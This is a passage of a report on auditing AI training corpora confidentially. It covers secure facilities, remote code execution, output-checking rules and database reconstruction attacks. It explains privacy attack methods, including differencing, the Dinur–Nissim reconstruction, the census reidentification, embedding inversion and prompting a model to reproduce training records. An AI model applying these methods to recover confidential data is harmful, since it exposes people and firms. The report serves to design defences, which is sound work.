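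On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had confirmed the platform met its requirements, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. On 26 November the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invited researchers to a session about the "staged reopening". Access therefore seemed to be returning, or about to return, at the end of November, about seven months after the closure.

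### Protecting a training corpus

Several controls would have disrupted the UK Biobank breach. A fingerprint login like CASD's would have made it much harder to borrow a colleague's account, and a supervised room would have made it harder still. An airlock would very probably have caught the patient tables, since a file with hundreds of thousands of rows looks nothing like a research result. Only a ban on downloads from the start would have prevented the GitHub postings, because researchers had the files on their own computers.

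AI developers can impose that ban easily, because they have no 12-year history of downloads to undo. They also have less reason to delay building an airlock. UK Biobank estimated that it would need 80 checkers for more than 28,000 researchers, or about one for every 350. An audit team might have ten members, and one or two trained checkers could probably read everything it wanted to take out.

The size of a training corpus makes it hard to steal whole. Filming 400 million documents at one a second would take more than 12 years. Exporting them as files would produce far more data than the small tables and charts that normally leave such a facility, and a simple limit on file size would block the export. After its breach, UK Biobank announced limits on export size and daily monitoring of downloads, according to Academic Jobs, a recruitment site. Large exports are easy to notice only if someone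 is monitoring them, and UK Biobank learned about its missing records from a stranger's email.

The most valuable facts about a corpus are short and therefore easy to copy. A list of 50 sources with their percentages fits on one screen, so an auditor could photograph it or copy it by hand in a few minutes. UK Biobank's committee expects that, once output checks are in place, a breach like the one in April "should no longer be possible". That is reasonable for tables of half a million patients, but output checks cannot offer the same assurance for a few lines of text.

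A better defence is to keep such facts off the screen unless the audit needs them. An auditor looking for personal data can read documents without seeing which source each came from or how the developer filtered them. But a random sample still reveals the composition of whatever it comes from. If 20% of a corpus is computer code, an auditor who reads 1,000 documents chosen at random can estimate that share to within about 2.5 percentage points by counting. The developer could reduce this leak by sampling only from the part of the corpus being audited, if the auditor can confirm that nothing relevant lies outside it.

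An auditor might also train a classifier on confidential documents inside the facility and hope to take it away for the next audit. UK Biobank's committee warns that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records. A checker cannot find copied text by reading a model's weights, so the safest rule is to keep any model trained on the corpus inside the facility.

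Logs and import checks raise a problem that UK Biobank did not have, because its researchers were not investigating it. If the developer being audited runs the facility, it can see every search the auditor makes in the logs, and could work out what the auditor suspects and prepare a defence. It could also see the auditor's private test questions through import checks. An independent operator could run the facility instead and withhold the logs from the developer unless there was evidence of a leak. The operator should still review the logs for unusual activity, since they do little to prevent a breach if nobody reads them until afterwards.

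## Running the auditor's code without showing the data

In remote execution, the user submits code, the data holder runs it, and the user receives only the cleared results. This keeps the data off the user's screen, where they could photograph or remember it even in a locked-down room or remote desktop.

### From mock data to a cleared result

Suppose an economist wants to compare wages at firms that bought robots with wages at firms that did not. The work has six steps:

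1. The data holder supplies a description of the data and a file of mock data, meaning invented records with the same structure as the real ones. The file has columns for wages and robot purchases, but the firms in it do not exist.
2. The economist writes a program on an ordinary computer and tests it on the mock data. The resulting wage figures mean nothing, but the test shows whether the program runs.
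3. The economist submits the program.
4. The data holder checks it for commands that would expose individual firms.
5. The data holder runs it on the real data.
6. The data holder checks the output and sends it to the economist if it contains nothing confidential.

sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a handbook chapter for statistical offices, gives examples of what the reviewer looks for in step 4. A command that lists records is easy to spot, but one that prints the residuals of a regression is less obvious. A residual is a record's true value minus the value the regression predicts for it, so anyone who has the residual and the prediction can add them to recover the confidential figure.

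Checking also takes a lot of staff time. Researchers usually try several versions of an analysis before settling on one, and staff have to check them all because they can't know which will be the last. Germany's official research centres reduce this work by setting rules for researchers' programs. According to sdcTools, researchers must explain each step in comments and mark which results they want released and which are only there to help the checker.

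### LISSY

The Luxembourg Income Study (LIS) has collected household surveys on income and wealth since 1983 and put them into a common format so that researchers can compare countries. The countries that supply the surveys restrict access to the records, so LIS does not let anyone download them. Instead, it built LISSY, one of the oldest remote-execution systems. LISSY was running by 2002, according to Gornick (2014) in *Luxembourg Income Study*. Researchers first sent requests and received results by email, as Coder describes in *User Services and Data Management in the Luxembourg Income Study*. They now use a web page, and LIS says they usually have their results within a couple of minutes.

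LISSY is this fast because software does most of the checking. It scans every program before the run and every output afterwards, and holds anything suspicious for staff to review. LIS tells users of the statistics package Stata, for example, not to use the command "list", which prints records, or "dir", which shows the files in a folder. The system also holds back very long outputs, and staff must approve any outside file a researcher wants to use with the data.

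LIS's *Job Submission* forbids frequency tables of continuous variables such as income. Few households have exactly the same income, so such a table would nearly list the individual records. Researchers who try to view individual records can lose their access.

By November 2025 the Luxembourg Income Study (LIS) collection covered nearly 1,000 studies from more than 50 countries, according to ADR UK's *Luxembourg Income Study joins the SafePod Network* (2025). Gornick (2013) counted 844 researchers in the United States registered since 2007, about 30% of all active users, which implies roughly 2,800 worldwide at the time. Smeeding, the study's first director, has called remote access "the key to LIS user growth".

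The ADR UK announcement also said that researchers in Britain could now access the data through SafePods, secure rooms at universities and research organisations. This suggests that remote execution doesn't meet every need, even after more than twenty years of refinement.

### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY runs researchers' programs on the patient records of family doctors in England. The University of Oxford and its partners built it in 2020 to study COVID-19, and an early study looked for risk factors for death among 17 million patients. The platform now covers about 58 million. In 2023 the health service announced that it would extend the platform's use to other major diseases.

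Researchers write and test their programs on mock data. The programs then run where the records are already stored, so nobody has to copy them for research. Researchers must publish their code, and the platform keeps a public log of the jobs it runs, so outsiders can see how researchers have used the records even when an analysis never led to a paper.

Researchers see only aggregated results, but even these are confidential until someone has checked them. Under OpenSAFELY's *Incident Management Policy*, a researcher who passes on unchecked results, photographs them or shows them to someone else on a shared screen has caused an incident. The whole project team must then stop work until the platform's incident team lets it resume.

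Even if an auditor ran code remotely and never saw a document, a photograph of one unchecked table of results could reveal the composition of the training corpus.

### A trial on a language-model corpus

PySyft, a free software library from OpenMined, manages remote execution of Python programs. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how a company would use it. The company loads its real data and a mock version onto a server. The auditor downloads the mock version, writes code for it and sends the code to the company, which approves or refuses it.

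In 2023, outside researchers used PySyft to study recommendations on the French video site Dailymotion without seeing the underlying data. They found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*).

EleutherAI and OpenMined then tried the method on text. *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* (Bejan and Huebner, 31 October 2024) reports the results. EleutherAI held the corpus and acted as the developer. An evaluator who could not read the corpus had to determine whether it contained text about three biological agents: *Bacillus subtilis* (a common soil bacterium), the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults. The organisers chose these fairly benign agents to stand in for dangerous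 ones.

The corpus had over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages from the Falcon-RefinedWeb dataset or examples from OpenOrca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. The UK AI Safety Institute added a private set with a lot of material on the three agents.

The example code for the trial, described in Ecosyste.ms' *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), uses two servers. The evaluator can log in to one, which holds only fake data. The other is a private server inside the laboratory's network that holds the real corpus. A laboratory representative reviews the evaluator's code and brings the results back from the private server.

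The evaluator searched the corpus with a standard method called TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It scores each document by how often a word appears in it, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. In its simplest form the score is

number of times the word appears in the document × log(N ÷ n),

where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 200,000 documents, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of log(1), or zero. A word that appears in only 20 has a weight of log(10,000), which is 4 in base 10, so a document that uses it three times scores 12. The search returns the documents with the highest scores. It works only on the words themselves, so it misses a document that describes the same organism by another name.

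EleutherAI published these figures:

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of corpus returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |
| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |

Precision is the share of the returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search returned. The RSV search returned 0.03% of the corpus, or about 60 documents. Its precision was 11%, so about seven of those were relevant. Its recall was 60%, so the corpus contained about 11 relevant documents, of which the search missed four. By the same arithmetic, the influenza search missed nine or ten of about 22 relevant documents, and the subtilis search missed about four of 20.

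EleutherAI says the evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents. The shares in the table imply about 20 for subtilis and 60 for each of the other terms, so either the searches returned many of the same documents or the figure of 60 is for a single search. EleutherAI's staff reviewed the results and then gave the evaluator only a summary.

The subtilis search probably did best because people write that name in fewer ways, according to EleutherAI. "RSV" has other meanings, such as the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which may have caused some of the false alarms. Many of the missed documents were about laboratory products and reagents.

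The evaluator only needed to learn whether the corpus contained text on the three agents, and it did. The trial is good evidence that the procedure works when both sides want it to. It is weaker evidence that the procedure would work on a commercial corpus, which can be thousands of times larger. If a search returned 0.03% of 400 million documents, somebody would have to review 120,000 of them. Most would probably be false alarms, since few real corpora would contain a special set of documents on the subject.

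### Measuring what a search missed

The organisers could calculate recall because they knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit nobody knows this, and the auditor cannot browse the corpus to find out.

This matters most when the search finds nothing. Suppose a corpus contains five documents on a dangerous virus and the search has a recall of 60%. If each document had an independent 40% chance of being missed, the search would miss all five only about 1% of the time. But misses are rarely independent. If all five documents spell out the virus's name and the auditor searches for the abbreviation, the search will miss all five.

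EleutherAI concluded that evaluators must measure how well their method works before they use it remotely. An auditor could do this with a labelled test set, in which experts have marked each document as relevant or not. The auditor would run the search on the set, see which relevant documents it missed, and add the missing names and spellings to the search terms. The result is reliable only if the test set resembles the corpus. To make the test more realistic, the developer could mix labelled documents into a copy of the corpus before the search, much as the trial included the AI Safety Institute's set.

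EleutherAI also suggests that developers release small samples of documents so that the evaluator can see where the search went wrong. A random sample would be little use for rare material. In the trial, 1,000 random documents would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the four relevant ones that the RSV search missed. Documents that scored just below the cutoff would be more informative, because they would include the relevant documents missed by a search that was slightly too strict.

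### Finding questions without browsing

Auditors often don't know what to ask until they have seen some of the data. With remote execution, Hong and colleagues might have received only a count of the CommonPool images their software flagged, including false alarms.

Mock data is much less useful for writing code to analyse text than for writing code to analyse official statistics. An economist can learn the name and format of every column from a mock file, which is most of what they need to write a program. A text corpus may have just one important column, the text itself. An auditor can't learn from invented documents which languages the corpus contains, how its authors spell a virus's name or how much of it is junk. An auditor could practise on public web text instead, since most large corpora draw on the web, but this would not help with licensed books or private data.

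Combining remote execution with a secure facility would work better. The auditor would read a random sample of a few thousand documents in the facility, use it to develop searches and classifiers, and then run them remotely on the whole corpus. The developer would have to accept that the sample reveals something about the corpus's composition, but the auditor would not have free use of hundreds of millions of documents.

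### When the developer reviews the code

In PySyft's basic arrangement, the company under audit controls every step after the auditor submits the code. Beers and Toner point out that in the deployments they studied, the company could refuse any question.

Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research. Their example is a proposed American law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, under which social media companies would have to give information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. They also argue that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. Their argument warrants some caution, because OpenMined lists their research centre at Georgetown University among PySyft's early supporters.

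A dishonest developer could also approve the code and falsify the answer. In OpenMined's tutorial, the developer runs the auditor's program and uploads the result to a server for the auditor to collect, and nothing in that step prevents it from uploading a different number. OpenMined acknowledges that in this basic version the auditor must trust that the data is genuine, and it proposes more elaborate versions that check this. An auditor would need separate proof that the developer had used the promised data.

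Even an honest developer would find the review difficult. LISSY can block a short list of commands because its users mostly run standard statistics, but an audit program could contain any Python code. A program that should return a count could hide a confidential sentence in the digits of a very long number. If the auditor submits a classifier, a reviewer can read the code around it but can't tell from its millions of numerical weights what it will flag. A developer would have good reason to refuse code it didn't understand, but an outsider could not easily tell whether that was the real reason for the refusal.

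An independent reviewer would help with both problems, if the developer could raise security objections but not decide on them. OpenSAFELY's public log is also worth copying. If an AI audit's log recorded refused requests and the reasons, a developer could not quietly turn down every awkward question. The log might have to stay sealed until the audit was over, because publishing the code would reveal the search terms.

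### Hiding the questions from the developer

A developer that reviews an auditor's code learns what the auditor is looking for, just as it would from the logs of a secure facility. With remote execution, it learns this before the search runs, so it could delete the relevant documents from the copy under audit. The questions themselves may also be sensitive. For example, a government might not want a company to know which pathogens it considers most dangerous.

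According to Beers and Toner, OpenMined was working in early 2025 on features that would let researchers keep their code private. This would hide the researchers' questions from the developer, but it would also prevent the developer from checking the code for leaks. The developer would then have to rely on restricting the output, for example to a single yes or no, and on limiting how many queries the auditor could run.

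OpenMined has also run hidden questions on models inside sealed hardware that neither side can look into. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the biology questions used to test the model. The trial used a public model, GPT-2, and public questions because its aim was to test the procedure.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test in which the AI auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran unreleased prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

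Neither test searched a training corpus, and developers may be slower to agree to that. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was already available to the public, so its replies revealed little that a customer could not have obtained. A hidden search of a corpus would return facts that the developer has never disclosed, and the developer would not be allowed to read the questions.

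## Checking results before they leave

Secure rooms, remote desktops and remote execution all depend on output checking, in which someone examines each result before the user can take it away. A member of staff checks the table or chart against a few numerical rules, then either releases it or returns it with a reason. Two people typically check each output, according to the *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) from SACRO, a British project to speed up the work.

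Checkers look for mistakes by honest users. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, assumes that nobody is falsifying results to smuggle data out, reasoning that a checker probably couldn't detect this and that vetting should have excluded anyone who would try it.

### Minimum counts

The main rules come from business statistics, where each figure in a table is a total for several firms. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) sets them out for European statistical offices. Its chapter *Magnitude tabular data* explains them with a table of mining companies' sales by region.

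If a region has one mining company, the regional sales total is that company's sales. If it has two, each can subtract its own sales from the total and learn the other's. With three, no company can do this alone. The usual textbook form of the minimum-count rule therefore requires at least three contributors to a figure. According to Ritchie, most research facilities now require five or ten, to leave a margin for error and make it harder to extract a figure by comparing two results.

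### Dominance and the p-percent rule

The chapter assumes that the person trying to work out a firm's figures is probably a competitor who knows the industry well, so the rules fit a table of the companies that supply text to an AI developer.

Suppose an auditor wants to publish the total amount of licensed news in a corpus, 1,000 million words. One publisher supplied 800 million, another 170 million, and a dozen small ones the remaining 30 million. With 14 contributors, the total meets a minimum of ten contributors. But the publisher of the 170 million words can subtract them from the total and conclude that its largest rival supplied at most 830 million, which is less than 4% above the true figure.

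The p-percent rule catches this. A figure is unsafe if

total − largest contribution − second-largest contribution < p% of the largest contribution.

Here the left side is 1,000 − 800 − 170 = 30. If p is 10, the right side is 10% of 800, or 80. Since 30 is less than 80, the checker withholds the figure. If the small publishers had supplied at least 80 million words, the rival's estimate would have been at least 10% too high, and the checker could have released the figure. The rule uses the second-largest contributor because that contributor can subtract the most from the total and so make the closest estimate.

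Under an older dominance rule, a figure counts as unsafe if its largest few contributors supply more than a set share of the total. The news figure fails if the limit is 90% for the top two contributors, who supplied 97%, but passes if the limit is 90% for the largest alone, even though the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest's contribution very closely. The chapter recommends the p-percent rule over both versions.

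Two facilities could also make opposite decisions about the same table without either making a mistake, because reasonable rules can give different results. Ritchie gives the example of a total made up of 20 contributions, the largest £2,301 and the next £624. The other 18 add up to £300, or 13% of the largest, so the total passes the p-percent rule at 10%. But the top two make up 90.7% of the total, so it fails a rule that limits their share to 90%.

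Statistical offices try to keep the value of p secret. Suppose a checker had released a total of 1,000 million words, and the publisher with 170 million knew that p was 10. That publisher would know that the small publishers had together supplied at least a tenth as much as the leader. It could then work out that the leader had supplied at most about 755 million words, rather than the 830 million limit it would get from subtraction alone.

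The checker should also group suppliers by owner before applying any of these rules. Ten news sites that belong to one company count as one contributor, just as a firm's branches do in business statistics. If the table includes totals, hiding one figure usually means hiding another, since a reader could otherwise recover the first by subtraction. Checkers can end up withholding many figures. In the US Economic Census, the Census Bureau suppresses about a million figures in each of 18 sectors before it hides any extra ones to prevent subtraction, according to Wang (2015).

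### Fixed rules or judgement

In a rules-based system, a limit has no exceptions. If the minimum count is ten, a count of nine cannot be released. In a principles-based system, the same limit is a rule of thumb. A researcher can ask for an exception by showing that the result reveals nothing confidential, that the detail matters to the research, and that they rarely make such requests.

The checker can also refuse a result that passes. Alves and Ritchie's *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens* gives an invented table in which all 20 men with diabetes have a body mass index above 25. Twenty men are enough to pass a minimum count, but anyone who knows that a man in the data has diabetes can tell from the table that he is overweight. Checkers call this class disclosure.

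Alves and Ritchie prefer the principles-based system. They argue that a limit without exceptions has to both protect confidentiality and let useful results out, and that tightening it for one purpose makes it worse for the other. If researchers can ask for exceptions, the facility can set a strict limit and still release useful results.

Data holders often prefer fixed rules because they are easier to explain and need less training. Such rules can also work well. Norway's microdata.no, where a computer makes every decision, started with a minimum of 1,000 observations for tables, and Alves and Ritchie report that its users like it. A 2016 poll of 12 research centres found an even split between rules-based and principles-based systems. By 2023 Ritchie thought most organisations were moving towards the principles-based system in practice. In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's current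 guidance, *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), also leaves room for judgement by allowing different solutions for different datasets.

Alves and Ritchie concede that nobody has properly compared the costs of the two systems. Ritchie ran the ONS facility where staff developed the principles-based approach, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

Relying on a checker's judgement works best when the researcher and the checker trust each other. In an AI audit they may be opponents, and a developer that checks the results of an audit of itself could call any embarrassing result confidential. For counts and rates, the auditor and the developer would do better to agree on fixed limits before the audit starts. An independent checker could then decide on exceptions and on results that no rule covers.

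### Sorting results by risk

Researchers use too many statistical methods for each to have its own rule. *Towards a comprehensive theory and practice of output SDC* (Derrick, Green and colleagues, 2023) groups them by what can go wrong. It calls the groups "statbarns", after the way a farmer sorts livestock into barns. For example, a mean and a total belong in the same group because anyone who knows the number of contributors can calculate one from the other.

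Ritchie's guide has 14 groups. "Safe" types need only a quick check, and "unsafe" ones need a proper look each time. Five of the groups show how the scheme might apply to a corpus:

| Type of result | Main danger | Class | Example from a corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | A small count points to one person or firm | Unsafe | Documents from each website |
| Means and totals | One contributor dominates | Unsafe | Words from each publisher |
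| Maximum and minimum | The figure may describe a single record | Unsafe | Length of the longest document |
| Regression coefficients | Very little, if the data far outnumber the coefficients | Safe | Effect of a page's length on its chance of passing a filter |
| Clusters | Not yet analysed | Unknown | Documents that software has grouped by topic |

These classes concern individual records. The regression in the table would reveal nothing about any one page, but a rival might learn from it how the developer's filter works.

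The scheme is also unfinished. Ritchie describes three of the 14 groups as very well understood, two as confirmed and seven as provisional. Nobody has done the basic analysis for the other two. One of these is clusters, which is a problem for corpus audits because grouping documents by topic is an obvious way to explore a large collection of text.

### ACRO and SACRO

Software can do some of this checking while the researcher works. One such tool, ACRO, began as a prototype for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The SACRO (semi-automated checking of research outputs) project rebuilt it as a free toolkit. Preen, Albashir and colleagues describe how the toolkit works in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*.

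The researcher types the usual command for a table or regression with "acro" in front. The software produces the result and tests it against the facility's limits. By default, it requires at least ten contributors, sets p at 10, and fails a figure if the top two contributors supply 90% or more. The researcher can hide the figures that fail, remove the result, or ask for an exception and give a reason. The software does not evaluate the reason. A human checker then sees the table with the problem figures in red and makes the decision.

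The demonstration includes a table of 24 figures showing average grant income by year and grant type. Seven figures failed the checks, six because they had fewer than ten contributors and one because it broke the p-percent rule despite having enough contributors.

*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020) explains why software is useful for checking dominance. A checker can hardly ever see dominance in a finished table, because the table does not show individual contributions, and researchers often skip the test. Software can run the test on the underlying data every time.

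Software is much worse at recognising what a result means. A program might block the statement that nobody in a group went to college. It would probably miss the same fact if the researcher wrote that 37% of the group left school with no qualifications and 63% had only school qualifications.

A "pass" from ACRO means only that a result has met the minimum tests. The version that Preen and colleagues describe does not compare results with each other, so it cannot detect when several releases together leak confidential data. Researchers can submit other types of file through the same system, but the software does not analyse them.

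The published tests of ACRO mostly check whether the software runs. Automated tests cover more than 99% of its Python code, and five British research facilities gave feedback and tried installing it. Organisations deploying it include Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales. Preen and colleagues do not report how many disclosures ACRO catches or misses, or how much time it saves.

### Workload, delay and mistakes

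Most checking is routine. Alves and Ritchie estimate that software could handle 80–90% of results. Another 10–20% need some human judgement, and 1–2% are new types that need an expert.

In 2010 five checkers at the ONS facility handled about 2,000 requests, each spending two or three hours a week on the work. That is roughly 20 minutes per request, although a request could be anything from a single regression to dozens of linked tables. Automated systems can handle far more. LISSY, which sends only suspicious jobs to staff, processed 73,000 in 2018.

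According to SACRO, a single result should take minutes to check, but researchers at some facilities wait ten days because of the number of requests. SACRO also says that using two expert checkers is a significant expense, though it gives no figure, and suggests that software could replace one of them. Members of the public whom the project consulted worried that checkers might be less attentive once the software had marked a result green.

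The evidence on accuracy is thinner. Ritchie describes an exam for output checkers that included a wage regression with two yes/no variables, male and white, and a term for their combination. Anyone could add up the coefficients to get the average wage of each of the four groups, so the regression was equivalent to a table and needed a table's checks. The vast majority of candidates failed to notice. This suggests that trained people can miss a disclosure in a familiar format, although the averages would not necessarily have exposed anyone and an exam is not the same as daily work.

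Facilities also disagree about the rules. British checkers commonly follow the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs*, written by Safe Data Access Professionals, a network of people who work in secure facilities. According to Preen and colleagues, DataSHIELD, a system that lets researchers analyse data without seeing it, departs from the handbook by releasing maximum and minimum values.

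SACRO recommends that facilities monitor the error rates of both people and software, but reports no rates. Facilities that use two checkers could measure disagreement with little extra work by having them decide separately and recording how often they differ.

### Counts and rates from a corpus

Most of an auditor's figures are counts and rates, which fit the old rules with two changes.

Minimum counts exist to protect people and firms, so the checker should ask whether a figure exposes any of them before suppressing it. Suppose an auditor finds four documents about making a virus more transmissible. A checker who required at least ten would suppress the audit's most important finding. The checker should apply the same test to zeros, which ACRO treats as disclosive by default, because a count of zero may be what the regulator wants to know and the developer wants to prove.

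The other change concerns large totals, which can reveal the makeup of the corpus. If licensed news came from 50 publishers of similar size, the total would pass every test described above, but a rival could still learn from it what the developer had bought. So the two sides need to agree in advance which totals are necessary to answer the audit question. Often a range is enough, or a yes or no on whether a share exceeds some limit.

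### Quotations, search hits and embeddings

Quoted text is harder to check because it is itself raw data. Alves and Ritchie group quotations and video images with individual records as "aliens", meaning outputs the facility was not designed to release. Statistical skill is little help with these, and someone senior has to decide whether the facility should release that kind of material at all.

Ritchie tells checkers to assume that a statistic is harmless unless they can think of a plausible chain of events that would expose someone. This makes sense for research statistics, which usually combine many records. Checkers should start from the opposite assumption for a quotation, because exposing someone can take very few steps. Even after a checker removes the author's name from a forum post, a reader may be able to paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original, which would reveal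 both the author and one of the developer's sources.

A paraphrase is usually enough to support a finding, which is why Hong and colleagues rewrote the captions in their CommonPool paper. The auditor can keep the exact text inside the facility under a reference number, so a regulator can check that the paraphrase is fair.

A list of search hits can leak a lot even if it quotes nothing from the training data. Web addresses reveal the developer's sources, and a list of hits on dangerous subjects shows readers where to find material on them. The number of hits can normally be released, but the list should stay with the training data.

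Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from, so the checker should treat them like the original documents. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that software can find similar texts. Although a checker who opens a file of embeddings sees only decimals, software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short passage from its embedding. Anyone with the same embedding program can also test whether a particular document is in the file.

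### Trained models

An auditor may also want to take away a classifier trained on documents from the corpus. Some types contain raw data by design. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores examples and compares each new document with them. A simple word-based classifier contains a vocabulary list, which may include the name of someone mentioned in a single document.

Neural network weights are harder to judge than regression coefficients. Coefficients count as safe, but checkers commonly require a regression to have at least ten more observations than coefficients. A small neural classifier might have 100 million weights and only 5,000 training documents, which gives it ample capacity to memorise passages.

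Statistical facilities are still working out how to check trained models. Preen and colleagues point to separate recommendations from GRAIMATTER, a British project on releasing models from secure facilities, and to a companion software package, sacroml. They may later add sacroml's results to the SACRO viewer.

A checker can attack a model before releasing it, for example with membership inference, which tests whether someone could tell that particular examples were in the training data. A successful attack is a good reason to refuse the release, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the release is safe, since someone else may find a better attack later.

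A classifier trained on the corpus should therefore normally stay inside the facility. If the auditor brought in a classifier trained elsewhere on public text, the checker can release it after confirming that the file has not changed.

### Three decisions on one report

Suppose a regulator asks whether a corpus contains private medical details. The auditor's draft report includes a table of sources, three quoted documents and a classifier. An independent checker applies a minimum of ten suppliers and a p of 10.

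The table gives the amount of text from each type of source, in millions of words. To check it, the auditor has to supply the contributions behind each figure:

| Source | Total | Suppliers | Largest | Second | Remainder | Remainder needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1,000 | 14 | 800 | 170 | 30 | 80 | Fails |
| Books | 300 | 2 | 180 | 120 | 0 | 18 | Fails |
| Health forums | 600 | 12 | 200 | 150 | 250 | 20 | Passes |

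The checker asks the auditor to combine news and books. If none of the suppliers share an owner, the new row has 16 suppliers and a total of 1,300. Subtracting the top two, 800 and 180, leaves 320, well above the required 80. This protects the suppliers from one another, but the table still shows how much text of each kind the developer used, which the regulator did not ask about. The checker therefore approves a version that gives only the percentage of documents with private medical details in each of the two remaining rows.

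The three quotations get different answers:

- The first is a forum post in which a woman describes her illness. The checker refuses it, even without her name, because a search engine would find the original. The auditor may write that the corpus includes a first-person account of a serious illness by someone whom readers could identify.
- The second is from a hospital leaflet that the software flagged by mistake. It names nobody and appears on hundreds of websites, so the checker allows two sentences as an example of a false alarm.
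- The third is a doctor's letter about a patient, from a licensed dataset that is not on the web. No search engine would find it, but the patient or a relative might recognise it, and the wording could identify the supplier. The checker allows only a statement that the corpus contains at least one such letter. The regulator's staff can read the original inside the facility.

The auditor trained the classifier on 5,000 documents from the corpus, some of which contain real medical details, so the checker refuses to release it. The report can include the classifier's precision and recall, along with the instructions that human readers followed when they labelled the documents. Another team could use those instructions to train a similar classifier on public text. The original classifier stays in the facility, where the next auditor can run it on a later version of the corpus.

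## How safe answers can add up to a leak

A checker can judge every result correctly and still let a secret out, because someone can combine the results afterwards. The simplest method is differencing, subtracting one permitted result from another to obtain a figure the checker would have refused.

Suppose an auditor asks how many documents in a corpus of 400 million are news articles. The answer is 60 million, from hundreds of publishers, so it passes the tests for a single table. The auditor then asks how many news articles don't carry a certain copyright line. The answer is 59 million, which passes too. But the line belongs to one publisher, so anyone with both figures can subtract them to learn that this publisher supplied a million articles.

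The auditor may have had a good reason for the second question, such as leaving out articles a colleague had already examined. The two counts could also come from different auditors, or from the same question asked before and after the developer dropped a publisher. A checker who sees only the second count can't detect the problem.

### Why many rough answers settle the data

An obvious defence is to make every answer slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how wrong the answers have to be. They treat a database as a list of n secret bits, d₁ to dₙ. In a corpus, dᵢ might be 1 if document i contains medical details and 0 if it doesn't. A query picks a set of documents, q, and its true answer is

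sum of dᵢ over every document i in q.

The data holder reports a number that is within some error E of the truth.

Suppose a data holder's answers about 100 documents are never off by more than 1. An attacker guesses which of the documents are medical and discards the guess if it disagrees with any answer by more than 1. If a guess wrongly marks three documents as medical, the true count for those three is 0, so the data holder reported at most 1. The guess implies 3, so the attacker discards it. A guess the attacker keeps can therefore wrongly mark at most two documents as medical and, by the same reasoning, miss at most two that are. It must be right about at least 96 of the 100 documents. In general, if answers are off by at most E, a guess the attacker keeps contains at most 4E mistakes.

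This version of the attack needs an answer for every possible set of documents, which means 2¹⁰⁰ answers for 100 documents. Dinur and Nissim showed that a fast algorithm can recover nearly all the bits from far fewer queries unless the errors are at least on the order of √n, which is 1,000 for a million documents. The general principle is that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* gives its textbook name as the "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery."

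The attacker must be able to ask about almost any set of documents. Tools for official statistics seldom allow this, but an auditor who can run code on a corpus could do it by selecting documents from a list of serial numbers. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole corpus, since a hundred interesting documents may be enough.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The review *Anonymization* identifies only one successful attack of this kind on real, ready-made statistics. The US Census Bureau carried it out on its own data.

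The bureau published tables containing more than 150 billion figures from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. But it released only a 10% sample of individual records, and those identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The bureau had assumed that tables reveal less than records do.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested this assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) by turning 34 of the 180 sets of tables back into records. In one block in South Dakota, one table shows a single resident, who is White. Another shows a White man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that nobody there is Hispanic. Together they give a full record that no single table contains. In larger blocks, the team treated every published figure as an equation and had software find a set of records that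 satisfied all the equations.

For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the tables when ages are in 38 groups. An attacker can confirm that no other set fits without seeing any confidential data. Nationwide, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched an original census record on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6% matched when exact age was used instead of age group.

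The rebuilt records have no names, so the team linked them by block, sex and age to marketing databases from about 2010. This attached names to 166 million records, and 68 million of those names (41%) were correct when checked against the census. The team then simulated an attacker with excellent information by taking identities, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself. This produced 268 million links, of which 78% were correct.

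### Was the attack better than guessing?

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the bureau had not compared its early results with guessing. They filled 10,000 imaginary blocks with people of random age and sex, then drew more age and sex combinations at random. These matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be correct 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the 46.48% the bureau had reported for its reconstruction.

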